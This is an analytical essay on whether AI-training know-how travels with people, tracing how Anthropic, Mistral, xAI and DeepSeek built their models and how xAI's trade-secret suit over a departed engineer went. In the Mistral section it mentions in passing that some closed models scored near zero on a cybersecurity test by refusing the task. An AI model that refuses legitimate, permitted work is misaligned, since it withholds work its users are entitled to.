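Brown had acquired his expertise recently, and mostly on the job. He was a start-up engineer who remembers getting a B minus or C plus in linear algebra. In 2015 he set out to teach himself machine learning in six months, with an online course, a couple of textbooks and one GPU. OpenAI hired him to build software for the game StarCraft because few people knew both machine learning and distributed systems, which split one job among many computers. He did no machine learning there for about nine months. After a year at Google Brain, he returned to OpenAI and built much of the engineering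 for GPT-3. He had a few years of directly relevant experience when he joined Anthropic.

Anthropic also gained a team whose members already knew how to work together, which Brown says got the company running faster. He says that the safety and scaling groups at OpenAI both reported to Dario and Daniela Amodei, and that they did all their communication in Slack channels that everyone could read. He thinks about 25 people from OpenAI had joined within a few months, a figure that may include the seven founders. A new company that hires 25 excellent strangers still has to learn whose judgment to trust when an error curve looks odd. Brown is describing his own company, and although the author lists confirm who moved, nobody can measure how many months the shared history saved.

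### What they had to build again

The founders had to leave OpenAI's code and cluster behind. Brown spent most of his first year building the software needed to train a model and getting the compute to run it on. He already knew the work would be difficult. In an August 2020 talk quoted in CEOInterviews' *Tom Brown on costs*, he had called GPT-3 "incredibly expensive and inconvenient", and said that even running the finished model took a "crazy distributed system".

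According to Y Combinator's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws* (2025), a summary of an interview with Joseph, the team wrote its own framework for dividing training among many machines. It wrote its own profilers, programs that record how long each step takes, because it needed to follow jobs running on many machines at once. It also worked out how its cloud provider had laid out the data centre. Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and two on the same network switch can usually do so faster than two at opposite ends of a building. Customers who rent the chips may see only a list of machines, but engineers who know the layout can assign adjacent parts of the model to nearby chips.

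Work like this can be worth a lot of money. According to Latent Space, the share of the chips' peak speed that went into useful training was about 32% for DeepMind's Gopher, 30% for Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG, and 46% for Google's PaLM. Going from 30% to 46% gives a team as much extra computing as buying about 50% more chips. The interview summary credits Anthropic's engineering with letting a small company compete with giants, but outsiders can't check how large the advantage was without Anthropic's percentages from those years.

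That summary and Summify's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws*, which covers the same interview, describe a need for people who can follow a problem from the model's learning behaviour down to the hardware. A similar shortage got Brown his job at OpenAI.

By December 2021 the new system worked. Askell and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the last. They kept every model's width at 128 times its number of layers and trained each one on 400 billion tokens of text. This consistency makes it easy to spot a model whose performance departs from the scaling trend.

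By the usual rule of thumb, the largest model took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, or 40% of GPT-3's training compute. It had fewer parameters than GPT-3 but was trained on more text, and a formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, published a few months later, predicts almost the same error for both. So Anthropic had probably matched GPT-3 in eleven months. The comparison is rough because the two companies used different data. The better balance between parameters and text may also have been partly luck, since Anthropic trained every model in the series on the same amount of text.

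Anthropic was already working on post-training too. Askell and colleagues found that a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words long, was enough to make a pretrained model behave like an assistant. They also let users choose the better of two answers, and studied models that learn to predict such choices. Reinforcement learning can then use these predictions to grade a model's answers, which is how OpenAI trained ChatGPT a year later. Brown and Dario Amodei had co-written the 2017 paper that this method builds on. In the same month, Meta's engineers were still restarting OPT-175B by hand.

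Amodei told Fortune (2023) that one of the big ideas behind Claude was constitutional AI. In this method, the model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, and AI judgements replace many human ones. Anthropic developed it in 2022, so the founders can't have brought it from OpenAI.

### Teams with the same paper and no veterans

Other teams built their copies of GPT-3 at about the same time without a founding group from OpenAI. Naver announced its model seven months before Anthropic's paper, AI21 Labs announced its model four months before, and Meta finished OPT-175B the month after. Evidently, a competent team with enough money could build such a model using published work and its own experiments.

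Anthropic did have less to build on than AI21, which dates from 2017, or Naver and Meta, which were large companies with their own engineers and machines. It went from nothing to a working series of models in eleven months. But it had far more than the four people and $10 million of compute that Cottier thought enough for a GPT-3-like model. Anthropic had perhaps 25 people from OpenAI and announced a $124 million funding round in May 2021. That would have paid for GPT-3's final training run at least ten times over, using either Cottier's figure of $12 million or the $5 million in the Y Combinator summary.

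The founders' reputation presumably helped to raise this money, though less so at first. Anj Midha, an early investor, says in Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic & How 21 of 22 VCs Rejected It* that 21 of 22 venture investors turned down the first round because they did not know what GPT-3 was. He has an obvious interest in telling it that way. By late 2023 Anthropic had raised at least $2.7 billion.

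The evidence that people carry know-how with them is stronger after 2021. AI21 had been ahead of Anthropic, but by March 2024 it had released nothing close to GPT-4. It also had much less money, so a lack of compute could explain this. Meta is a more useful comparison because it had read the same papers, had its own copy of GPT-3 by January 2022, and could afford more chips than Anthropic. Its best released model in March 2024 was still Llama 2, which was far behind both GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so money and papers were not enough for Meta in those two years.

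Meta may simply have been less committed. According to Y Combinator's summary, Joseph says some well-funded laboratories held back because their researchers preferred independent projects to one large shared engineering effort, and many doubted the scaling laws. If he is right, what Anthropic's founders brought with them was partly a conviction about what to work on. An organisation can acquire that conviction without hiring anyone, once it sees a product like ChatGPT succeed, but it would still have to learn how to do the work.

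Distillation is unlikely to explain Anthropic's start, because the company had a working assistant before ChatGPT existed and had pretrained its own models on web text and books even earlier.

The founders also could not have reached GPT-4's level using only what they had learned at OpenAI. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, some twenty months after they had left, and published almost nothing about how it did so. Anthropic had to develop its own methods over three years of experiments. Joseph described the process to 80,000 Hours in May 2024, when his pretraining team had grown to over 40 people. A researcher first tests an idea with little compute and then works up to versions that use more, which can take from a day to several months. Adding people helps only up to a point, because each experiment depends on the results of the last one. He said that Anthropic by then had a good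 deal of compute and data and was mainly short of people and time.

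## Mistral AI: a fast first model and a growing distance from the frontier

Three researchers from DeepMind and Meta started Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023. They released a good model within five months of founding the company, much faster than Anthropic did. But Mistral never reached the frontier, and after mid-2024 it fell further behind. One possible reason is that the founders' know-how went out of date once they left the laboratories where they learned it.

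### What the founders knew

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, had been a lead author of DeepMind's Chinchilla paper. He and his colleagues trained over 400 models to find the best way to split a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. They concluded that the two should grow in proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on the first LLaMA models at Meta, which deliberately trained them past that ratio. By the Chinchilla rule, a model with 7 billion parameters should get about 140 billion tokens, but Meta used a trillion. This uses training compute inefficiently but produces a strong model that is cheap to run.

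Mistral's first product followed directly from this experience. In *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, Mensch told the investor Elad Gil that many people were building on Meta's 7-billion-parameter model although it wasn't good enough. Mensch said his team knew it could make a much better one. The company started with no chips and worked up to about 500 in four months. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, which summarises a talk by Lample, six of the seven people at Mistral in June 2023 worked on data and one worked on the training code.

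Mistral AI released Mistral 7B on 27 September 2023. The company said it had taken three months to assemble the team, rebuild its training software and design a data pipeline from scratch. It had earlier planned to introduce its first models in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). In Mistral AI's own tests, the model beat Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was nearly twice its size, on every measure.

This is good evidence that hired or founding staff can bring know-how with them, though some of it was already public in the LLaMA paper. A good small model is also much easier to make than a frontier model, because it needs far less compute and a team can more easily start again if a run fails. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Mistral 7B scored about 60% and GPT-4 about 86%.

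### From second place to a long lag

The table compares Mistral's main releases with a leading model of the time. Developers reported most of the scores themselves, and they did not all run the tests the same way. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students. Chatbot Arena was called LMArena in December 2025.

| Release | Model | Months since founding | Test | Mistral | Leading model |
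|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | 5 | MMLU | 60.1% | GPT-4, 86.4% |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | 7 | MMLU | 70.6% | GPT-4, 86.4% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 10 | MMLU | 81.2% | GPT-4, 86.4% |
| July 2024 | Large 2 | 15 | MMLU | 84.0% | GPT-4o, 88.7% |
| June 2025 | Magistral Medium | 25 | AIME 2025 | 64.9% | OpenAI's o3, 88.9% |
| December 2025 | Large 3 | 31 | LMArena rating | 1,418 | Gemini 3 Pro, about 1,500 |

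Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, beat GPT-3.5. Ben's Bites' *How Mistral AI, an OpenAI competitor, rocketed to $2Bn in <12 months* says the margin was not large, but OpenAI was still selling GPT-3.5. Mistral therefore had its first competitive model after about seven months, compared with 26 months for Anthropic. However, Mistral had started two years later, when much more was publicly known about how to train such models, and GPT-3.5 was already a year old.

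Mistral Large brought the company closer to the frontier. According to DAIR.AI's summary, *Mistral Large*, Mistral presented the model as second only to GPT-4 among models that developers could buy access to. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus a week later. Mistral probably came closest to the frontier with Large 2. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 37 benchmarks, the company was about 5 months behind the frontier in July 2024 and nearly 18 months behind in February 2026.

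In between, OpenAI had introduced reasoning models, and Mistral took until June 2025 to release one.

### Magistral and the published recipe

*Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mistral built its first reasoning model by reinforcement learning, without training it on reasoning traces (written-out chains of steps) from other developers' models. The paper credits DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 with giving researchers crucial insights into the method. Mistral also started from DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

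In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. In Mistral's version, an answer gets a reward of 0.1 for the right format and another 0.9 if a program finds it correct, with small adjustments for length and language. The software then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If 4 of 16 properly formatted answers are correct, the average is 0.325, so each correct answer gets +0.675 and each wrong one −0.225, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, so Mistral left such groups out.

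The problems therefore had to be hard enough that the model sometimes failed, but not so hard that it always did. The team began with 699,000 mathematics problems and kept 38,000. It first had Large 2 try each problem 16 times, and dropped the problems that the model never solved or solved too often. Used alone, this filter would have discarded many good problems that were too difficult for Large 2. So the team trained a better model by reinforcement learning on the first selection, and used that model to reassess the whole collection. It also dropped problems where most of the model's answers agreed with one another but not with the official solution, since the official solution was probably wrong.

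The results below are percentages for a single attempt. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, which makes it the fairest comparison. DeepSeek trained R1 on worked reasoning examples before reinforcement learning.

| Test | Mistral Medium 3, the starting model | Magistral Medium | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.8 | 73.6 | 71.0 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.2 | 64.9 | Not reported | 70.0 |
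| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 29.1 | 59.4 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.6 | 70.8 | 73.3 | 71.5 |

Mistral roughly reproduced DeepSeek's result five months after DeepSeek published it. By then, DeepSeek had released an updated R1, in May 2025, that scored 87.5% on AIME 2025. Rastogi and colleagues did not include the updated model in their comparison.

Mistral did try distillation in a separate experiment. It trained Mistral Medium 3 on about 1.3 million answers that R1 had generated and other researchers had published, then applied reinforcement learning. The resulting model matched the original R1 in mathematics and code. This shortcut worked better, but Mistral released Magistral Medium, the model made without it. Outsiders cannot verify the company's claim that it used no such traces, because it has not published the training data for either Magistral Medium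 or the model it started from.

Mistral's engineers also learned things they could not have copied. DeepSeek had reported that small models gained more from distillation than from reinforcement learning alone. Mistral found the two about equal on AIME 2024 for a 24-billion-parameter model (65.4% and 65.8%), and using both worked better than either alone. In another experiment, the engineers gave partial credit for code that passed some of its tests. This wasted much less data, but the finished model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench.

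### Large 3 and DeepSeek's design

Mistral released Large 3 in December 2025, with 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) claims that Large 3 matches the best open-weight models that answer without a long chain of reasoning. Mistral promised to release a reasoning version later.

In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Sebastian Raschka found that the published model had the same architecture as DeepSeek V3, which was then a year old. The only difference in the language model was that Mistral had doubled the size of the experts and halved their number. The reports of copying are therefore correct about the architecture. But Mistral says it trained the parameters from scratch, and Raschka thinks it probably did, because it used its own tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens).

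A team can quickly copy an architecture from a paper and still need months to train a good model with it. Large 3 was about as good as DeepSeek V3.1, which was over three months old. The day before Large 3 came out, DeepSeek had released V3.2, and Raschka judged its reasoning version clearly better than Large 3. The LMArena ratings in the table imply that users would have preferred Large 3 to Gemini 3 Pro in about 38% of direct comparisons. But in *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3*, the specialist testing company Artificial Analysis rates the model below average even among non-reasoning open-weight models of similar size.

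Mistral previewed Large 4 in October 2026. By then it was aiming to compete mainly with the best open-weight models. Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026) reports Mistral's claim that Large 4 clearly beat every open-weight model from the United States or Europe. The claim does not cover Chinese models. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* describes early results in which Large 4 trailed GPT-6 Astra and two Chinese open-weight models on a software engineering test. It scored three times as high as GPT-6 Astra on a test of legal work.

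Mistral also reports excellent cybersecurity results, but they are hard to compare. Several closed models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored close to zero on one test because they refused the task, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*.

The finished version has 1.05 trillion parameters, 52 billion of them active, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). It still borrows from DeepSeek. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists it as using a modified form of DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which each token attends to only the 2,048 most relevant earlier ones. Several Chinese developers in the gallery use it too, so this isn't evidence that Mistral is unusually dependent on DeepSeek.

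### Why the lag grew

Mistral blames a lack of compute. It trained Large 3 on 3,000 NVIDIA H200 chips and Large 4 on about 4,000 newer ones (3,800, according to Computertrends). Lample told Journal du Net that most Chinese laboratories have two to three times as many, and that the biggest competitors use between several hundred thousand and a million. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, said in the same article that the company had mastered the rest of the recipe. The largest figures probably include chips that serve customers, which would exaggerate the difference in chips used for training. Mistral also had a reason to stress compute, since it had just raised about €3 billion, partly to buy more.

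Still, Mistral was short of chips. At 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 3,000 H200s would need more than six months to perform the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. New funding was also slow to add computing power. Mistral bought the chips for Large 4 with money from its 2024 investment round, and in October 2026 it was still waiting for the chips funded by its September 2025 round. Before it had its own data centre, it rented machines. In *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds*, an advertisement for the cloud company CoreWeave, Lacroix says that doing without such infrastructure would have delayed Mistral by at least a few months.

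Compute does not fully explain Mistral's distance from the frontier, because DeepSeek had trained V3 on about 2,000 chips a year before Large 3. Mistral used more chips and DeepSeek's design, but only matched a later version of V3. DeepSeek may have had more compute for experiments, which the size of the final cluster does not show.

Mistral's commercial aim probably also contributed to its falling behind. It sells to companies and governments that want control over their models, and its engineers spend time adapting models for them. By October 2026 it was also offering customers other developers' models, according to Tech.eu. Large 4's results fit this choice. Raschka gives its scores on version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. But Mistral has not given up on the frontier, since it keeps announcing frontier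 models, and it has not disclosed how it divides staff and chips between research and customers.

There is less evidence that Mistral lost the people who knew how to train models. "Mistral 7B" lists 18 authors, and 13 of them, including Mensch, Lample and Lacroix, appear among the contributors to Magistral. The lag had already grown by June 2025, so departures are unlikely to have been the main cause up to then. The contributor list doesn't show what happened afterwards, or whether the five missing authors had been especially important.

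The remaining possibility is that the know-how itself became outdated. When the founders left DeepMind and Meta, they had first-hand experience of pretraining dense models of up to about 70 billion parameters. This was more than enough for Mistral 7B, and much of what they knew, such as how to clean data, should have stayed useful for years. But leading developers then moved to reinforcement learning for reasoning, which the founders had not worked on at those labs, and Mistral followed only after DeepSeek published a method. Mistral's history with mixture-of-experts models is stranger. It adopted the design early with Mixtral, went back to a dense model for Large 2, and returned to mixtures of experts in Large 3, using the version that DeepSeek had developed in the meantime.

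Leaving a leading laboratory does not by itself make know-how stale, though. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and kept up, and Lample and Lacroix might not have stayed current at Meta, which also fell behind. Anthropic kept its know-how current by running large experiments for years, while Mistral had the compute for far fewer. A shortage of compute may therefore have limited both the size of Mistral's models and what its engineers could learn. This seems the most likely explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial.

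A better test would compare the quality of the models each team can pretrain with the same compute at the same date. If Mistral's were consistently worse, its recipe would be out of date. Outsiders can't make this comparison because Mistral published no technical report for Large 3, and they don't know how much text or compute it used. Magistral provides partial evidence for reinforcement learning, where Mistral needed only five months to reproduce a published method. The chips from the 2025 investment round should provide more. If Mistral has several times the compute and remains just as far behind, a shortage of chips will be a much weaker explanation for the gap.

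## xAI: experienced hires and the largest cluster

xAI had the chips that Mistral lacked. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, a month before Mistral started, with researchers and engineers from several leading laboratories. In 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 chips. It reached the frontier in about two years and then fell behind. By August 2026 it was close to the top again, although at least nine of the eleven people who had founded it with Musk had left.

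### The founding team

When Musk announced xAI in July 2023, its website listed twelve men, including himself. Fortune (2023) reported that most of them had worked at Google or DeepMind. *xAI org chart* (Beltran, 2023) lists most of the previous jobs described below.

| Founder | Earlier employer | Left xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Igor Babuschkin | OpenAI, DeepMind | August 2025 |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | 2024 |
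| Christian Szegedy | Google, for nearly 13 years | February 2025 |
| Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | Google | February 2026 |
| Zihang Dai | Google | March 2026 |
| Toby Pohlen | Google DeepMind | Early 2026 |
| Guodong Zhang | DeepMind | March 2026 |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google, DeepMind | Still there in mid-March 2026 |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft Research | January 2026 |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | February 2026 |
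| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | Still there in mid-March 2026 |

In its launch announcement, quoted in *Elon to explain the universe*, xAI claimed that team members had worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Minerva, Google's language model for mathematics. If so, a few of them had recent experience with very large models. xAI also mentioned Adam, an optimiser that Ba had co-invented and that is used to train most language models.

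Yang's research was the most directly useful for large training runs. He and his colleagues developed μTransfer, a method for scaling a model's starting values and learning rates with its width so that the best settings found on a small model stay close to the best for a large one. With the Adam optimizer, for example, a model eight times as wide gets one-eighth of the small model's learning rate in its hidden layers. In 2022 they tuned a model with 40 million parameters and applied the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than OpenAI's published GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took about 7% as much compute as the full training run. Since the method was public, xAI could have used it without hiring Yang, though he presumably knew its limits better than most readers did.

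Anthropic's founders had worked together at OpenAI, while xAI's came from half a dozen employers. Wu and Szegedy had written papers together at Google, but xAI's founders had never trained a large model as a team. If experience working together were essential, xAI should have started slowly.

### Grok-1 after four months

xAI developed its first models quickly. According to its *Announcing Grok* (2023), it trained a 33-billion-parameter prototype, Grok-0, after the July announcement, and this model came close to Meta's Llama 2 70B with half the training resources. By 3 November xAI had Grok-1, after about four months of development. It later released the parameters and disclosed that Grok-1 was a mixture of experts with 314 billion parameters, a quarter of them active for each token. Pretraining had finished in October. *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (Willison, 2024) notes that the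 company said very little about the training data.

xAI published the percentages below. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval tests whether a model can write short Python programs.

| Test | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | Grok-0 | Grok-1 | Claude 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.9 | 70.0 | 65.7 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K | 56.8 | 57.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 88.0 | 92.0 |
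| HumanEval | 29.9 | 48.1 | 39.7 | 63.2 | 70 | 67 |
| Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics | Not tested | 41 | 37 | 59 | 55 | 68 |

xAI added the Hungarian exam because it came out after the team had collected its training data, so the model could not have seen the answers. Grok-1 beat Claude 2 there despite trailing it by 25 points on GSM8K. But it was a single exam, and xAI graded the answers itself.

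Grok-1 beat GPT-3.5 on every test but was still far behind GPT-4. xAI took about eight months to produce this first competitive model, compared with seven months for Mistral and 26 for Anthropic.

The company also claimed "exceptional efficiency", which is doubtful. Mistral's Mixtral came out a month later and scored 70.6% on MMLU with about 13 billion active parameters. Grok-1 had nearly 80 billion, so it used about six times as much compute per token for a slightly better score. Neither company disclosed how many tokens it trained its model on, so outsiders can't compare total training compute.

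xAI wrote its own training software using Kubernetes (which manages jobs across many machines), the programming language Rust and JAX, a Google library for calculations on many chips. JAX was a natural choice for a team that came largely from Google, since most developers elsewhere used PyTorch. xAI chose Rust because the language prevents many of the bugs that are common in distributed systems, and a small team could not afford constant maintenance. The engineers listed the ways that chips fail, including loose connections, degraded memory and the occasional randomly flipped bit, and said their software detected and handled every type of failure automatically. xAI published no figures on interruptions, though, so this claim is hard to check.

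Distillation probably doesn't explain this start. In December 2023 users noticed that Grok had refused a request by citing OpenAI's policy. Babuschkin replied that the web was full of ChatGPT's answers and that xAI had picked some up by accident. Any developer that trained on recent web text would have had the same problem.

### The Colossus cluster

Musk said in early 2024 that Grok 2 needed about 20,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips and that Grok 3 would need 100,000. Data-centre companies told xAI that a cluster of that size would take 18 to 24 months, so xAI built its own in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee. It says it installed the first 100,000 chips in 122 days, finishing in September 2024, and the next 100,000 in another 92 days. It later started a larger site nearby, Colossus 2.

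The 122 days may slightly overstate xAI's speed, because some outside analysts doubted that the site had enough electricity at first to run all the chips at once. The company brought in mobile gas turbines while it waited for a bigger grid connection. Training also made power harder to manage, because the chips in a large run pause and resume together, which makes the cluster's demand swing sharply. xAI used Tesla batteries to smooth these swings. Musk's other companies already had a lot of this kind of know-how, which has little to do with language models.

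A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. In six days, it could do as much computation as Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4, whereas Mistral's 3,000 chips would have needed more than six months.

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and said it had used about ten times the compute of Grok 2. An early version took first place on Chatbot Arena, the site that put Anthropic at the frontier after 38 months. By the same measure, xAI got there after 23.

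Grok 4 followed in July 2025. According to a chart xAI showed at the launch, the company used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. That was about ten times what it had used for reinforcement learning on Grok 3. Reinforcement learning on that scale needs a large supply of tasks that a program can grade, and xAI said it had expanded its collection from mostly mathematics and code to many other subjects. Grok 4 scored 73 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 70. LMArena users ranked it lower, at about third.

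FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, counts about 28 months from xAI's founding to its reaching the frontier with Grok 4. The figure comes from a forecast about another new laboratory. That forecast counts a laboratory as having reached the frontier if it has a model in the top five on Artificial Analysis's index, or an unreleased model that independent experts judge broadly comparable to the leaders' best. This standard is looser than matching the best model available, but Grok 4 also met the stricter one. The date differs by five months from the Chatbot Arena date because the two use different tests.

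### What the extra compute bought

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took several times 10²⁶ FLOP to train, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the better comparison, because Anthropic released it a week after Grok 3 and the two scored almost the same on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that its model had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI therefore seems to have needed several times as much compute as Anthropic to reach similar performance.

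Its recipe may still have been only slightly worse. Prediction error falls so slowly with compute that offsetting a small weakness in data or design takes an enormous amount of compute. A small advantage that GPQA didn't measure could also account for much of the difference. xAI was in a hurry too, and a team with a huge new cluster can reasonably skip months of small experiments and train a bigger model right away.

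But a large cluster was not enough by itself. Meta trained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s at about the same time, and the model was a disappointment. xAI had similar resources and was a much newer organisation, which suggests that its people also mattered. Two companies are a small sample, though, and they differed in many other ways.

### Departures and a rebuilding

Grok 4's lead lasted about a month, until OpenAI released GPT-5. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were also ahead of it on Artificial Analysis's index.

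In February 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI. Electrek's *Musk admits xAI ‘not built right’* (2026) puts the combined company's value at $1.25 trillion and reports that Tesla had disclosed a $2 billion investment in xAI days before the deal. Musk wrote on 12 March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being "rebuilt from the foundations up", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).

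*Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that nine of Musk's eleven co-founders had left by then, along with about a dozen senior engineers. (Electrek counts ten of twelve.) Pohlen left weeks after taking charge of Macrohard, a project to build an agent that could do any office job, and xAI reportedly paused the project. Musk told staff that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones. The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* adds that the company was also cutting staff and trailed badly on coding benchmarks, and that Musk acknowledged Grok was behind its main competitors.

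To replace the people it had lost, xAI hired two employees from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Musk also apologised to good candidates xAI had turned down and said he was going back through their applications. SpaceX later agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion.

The results improved within months. FutureSearch dates xAI's return to the top tier to Grok 4.5 in July 2026. Grok 4.6 followed in August. According to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, it was essentially level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on Artificial Analysis's index and just behind Anthropic's Fable 5 Max. Musk promised Grok 4.7 within three to four weeks and predicted that it would beat every model then available. A portfolio manager told Axios that he would not say xAI had caught up, and the leading laboratories had stronger models that they had not yet released. The index covers only released models, so it doesn't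 measure that part of the lag.

### Whether the know-how left with the founders

The dates of the founders' departures don't fit well with the idea that xAI's know-how was mainly in their heads. If it had been, the company should have got worse after they left. Only three of the eleven had left by the end of 2025, when xAI had already lost its lead. Six more left between January and March 2026, some of them perhaps because the company was struggling. Any damage from their departure should have appeared in the models of mid-2026, but those models were much better.

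The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because Grok 4.5 came out only about four months after Musk's statement and a large model takes months to prepare and train. The founders who had just left may have chosen its data, tested its design or written much of its software. A company can also keep using departed employees' know-how as long as their code works and needs little change, so the loss would show when xAI next has to do something new.

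Another reason to think the founders were no longer indispensable by 2026 is that engineers who had learned the work at xAI could now do it themselves. One of them was Xuechen Li, whom xAI later sued. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he finished his doctorate at Stanford in 2024 and joined xAI that February as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped develop and train Grok and had access to every part of the company's technology. By xAI's account, he knew enough within 17 months to harm the company.

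### What xAI says one engineer took

xAI sued Li in August 2025. It alleges that on 25 July, about two weeks after Grok 4 came out, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system, then deleted his browser history and logs to hide it. He had just sold about $7 million of company shares. Three days later he resigned, having accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says he admitted the copying in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present. At a hearing, the alleged theft extended to the "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

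xAI claimed that the material could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of engineering. This is a plaintiff's estimate, and it seems too high for OpenAI. xAI had needed only 28 months to go from nothing to Grok 4, and OpenAI already had its own software, data and models. OpenAI could have used a few things, such as the settings for very large reinforcement-learning runs, but most of another company's code would not have worked on its systems. A new developer would have gained far more. The Stanford team that trained small GPT-2 models found its missing fix in other people's code, and a frontier laboratory's complete code base would contain thousands of such details, although the code alone would not show which of them mattered.

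The courts have decided much less than xAI alleged. On 2 September 2025, Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order against Li. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files. It also barred him from discussing the subject with OpenAI's staff. Lin found enough evidence for a temporary order but did not find that Li had stolen trade secrets.

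xAI's separate suit against OpenAI, filed that September, went worse for the company. It pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Lin dismissed it in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She wrote that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", as heise online's *No plausible claim* reports, but had no plausible one against OpenAI.

The amended version focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* describes xAI's argument that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other post-training, and wanted what Li knew about Grok 4. OpenAI replied that Li never worked there and that it had never obtained xAI trade secrets. Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June 2026. According to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses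 Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to disclose secrets, or that its engineers knew he might have disclosed any. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported in July that xAI had filed a notice of appeal.

Lin reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that xAI's theory could make them liable whenever they did. California also refuses to enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A company there can sue an engineer who takes its files, but it can do little to stop him from using his experience at a rival. xAI benefited from the same freedom in 2023, when it hired its founding team from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

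## DeepSeek: a laboratory staffed mostly from Chinese universities

DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in May 2023, hired almost nobody from the leading laboratories, unlike Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, which all began with people from them. It filled most of its technical posts with recent graduates of Chinese universities. In December 2024, 19 months after its founding, it released V3, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's seven-month-old GPT-4o in DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek is therefore the best available test of whether a new developer needs people with experience at a leading laboratory.

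### The hedge fund's clusters

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2015 to trade with mathematical models. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023) describes how the fund went from about 100 graphics chips in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019, and then built two supercomputers. The first had 1,100 chips and cost about 200 million yuan. The second, in 2021, had about 10,000 NVIDIA A100s and cost 1 billion yuan (roughly $155 million). When DeepSeek started, at most five companies in China had more than 10,000 such chips.

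Liang told Yu that trading needed only a few of the chips. He bought the rest mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do, and GPT-3 convinced him in 2020 that the field would need a great deal of compute. One of his business partners later told the Financial Times that nobody had taken his plan for a 10,000-chip cluster seriously (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Liang started buying in 2021, before the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China. By 2024 he was saying that DeepSeek's problem was the export bans rather than money.

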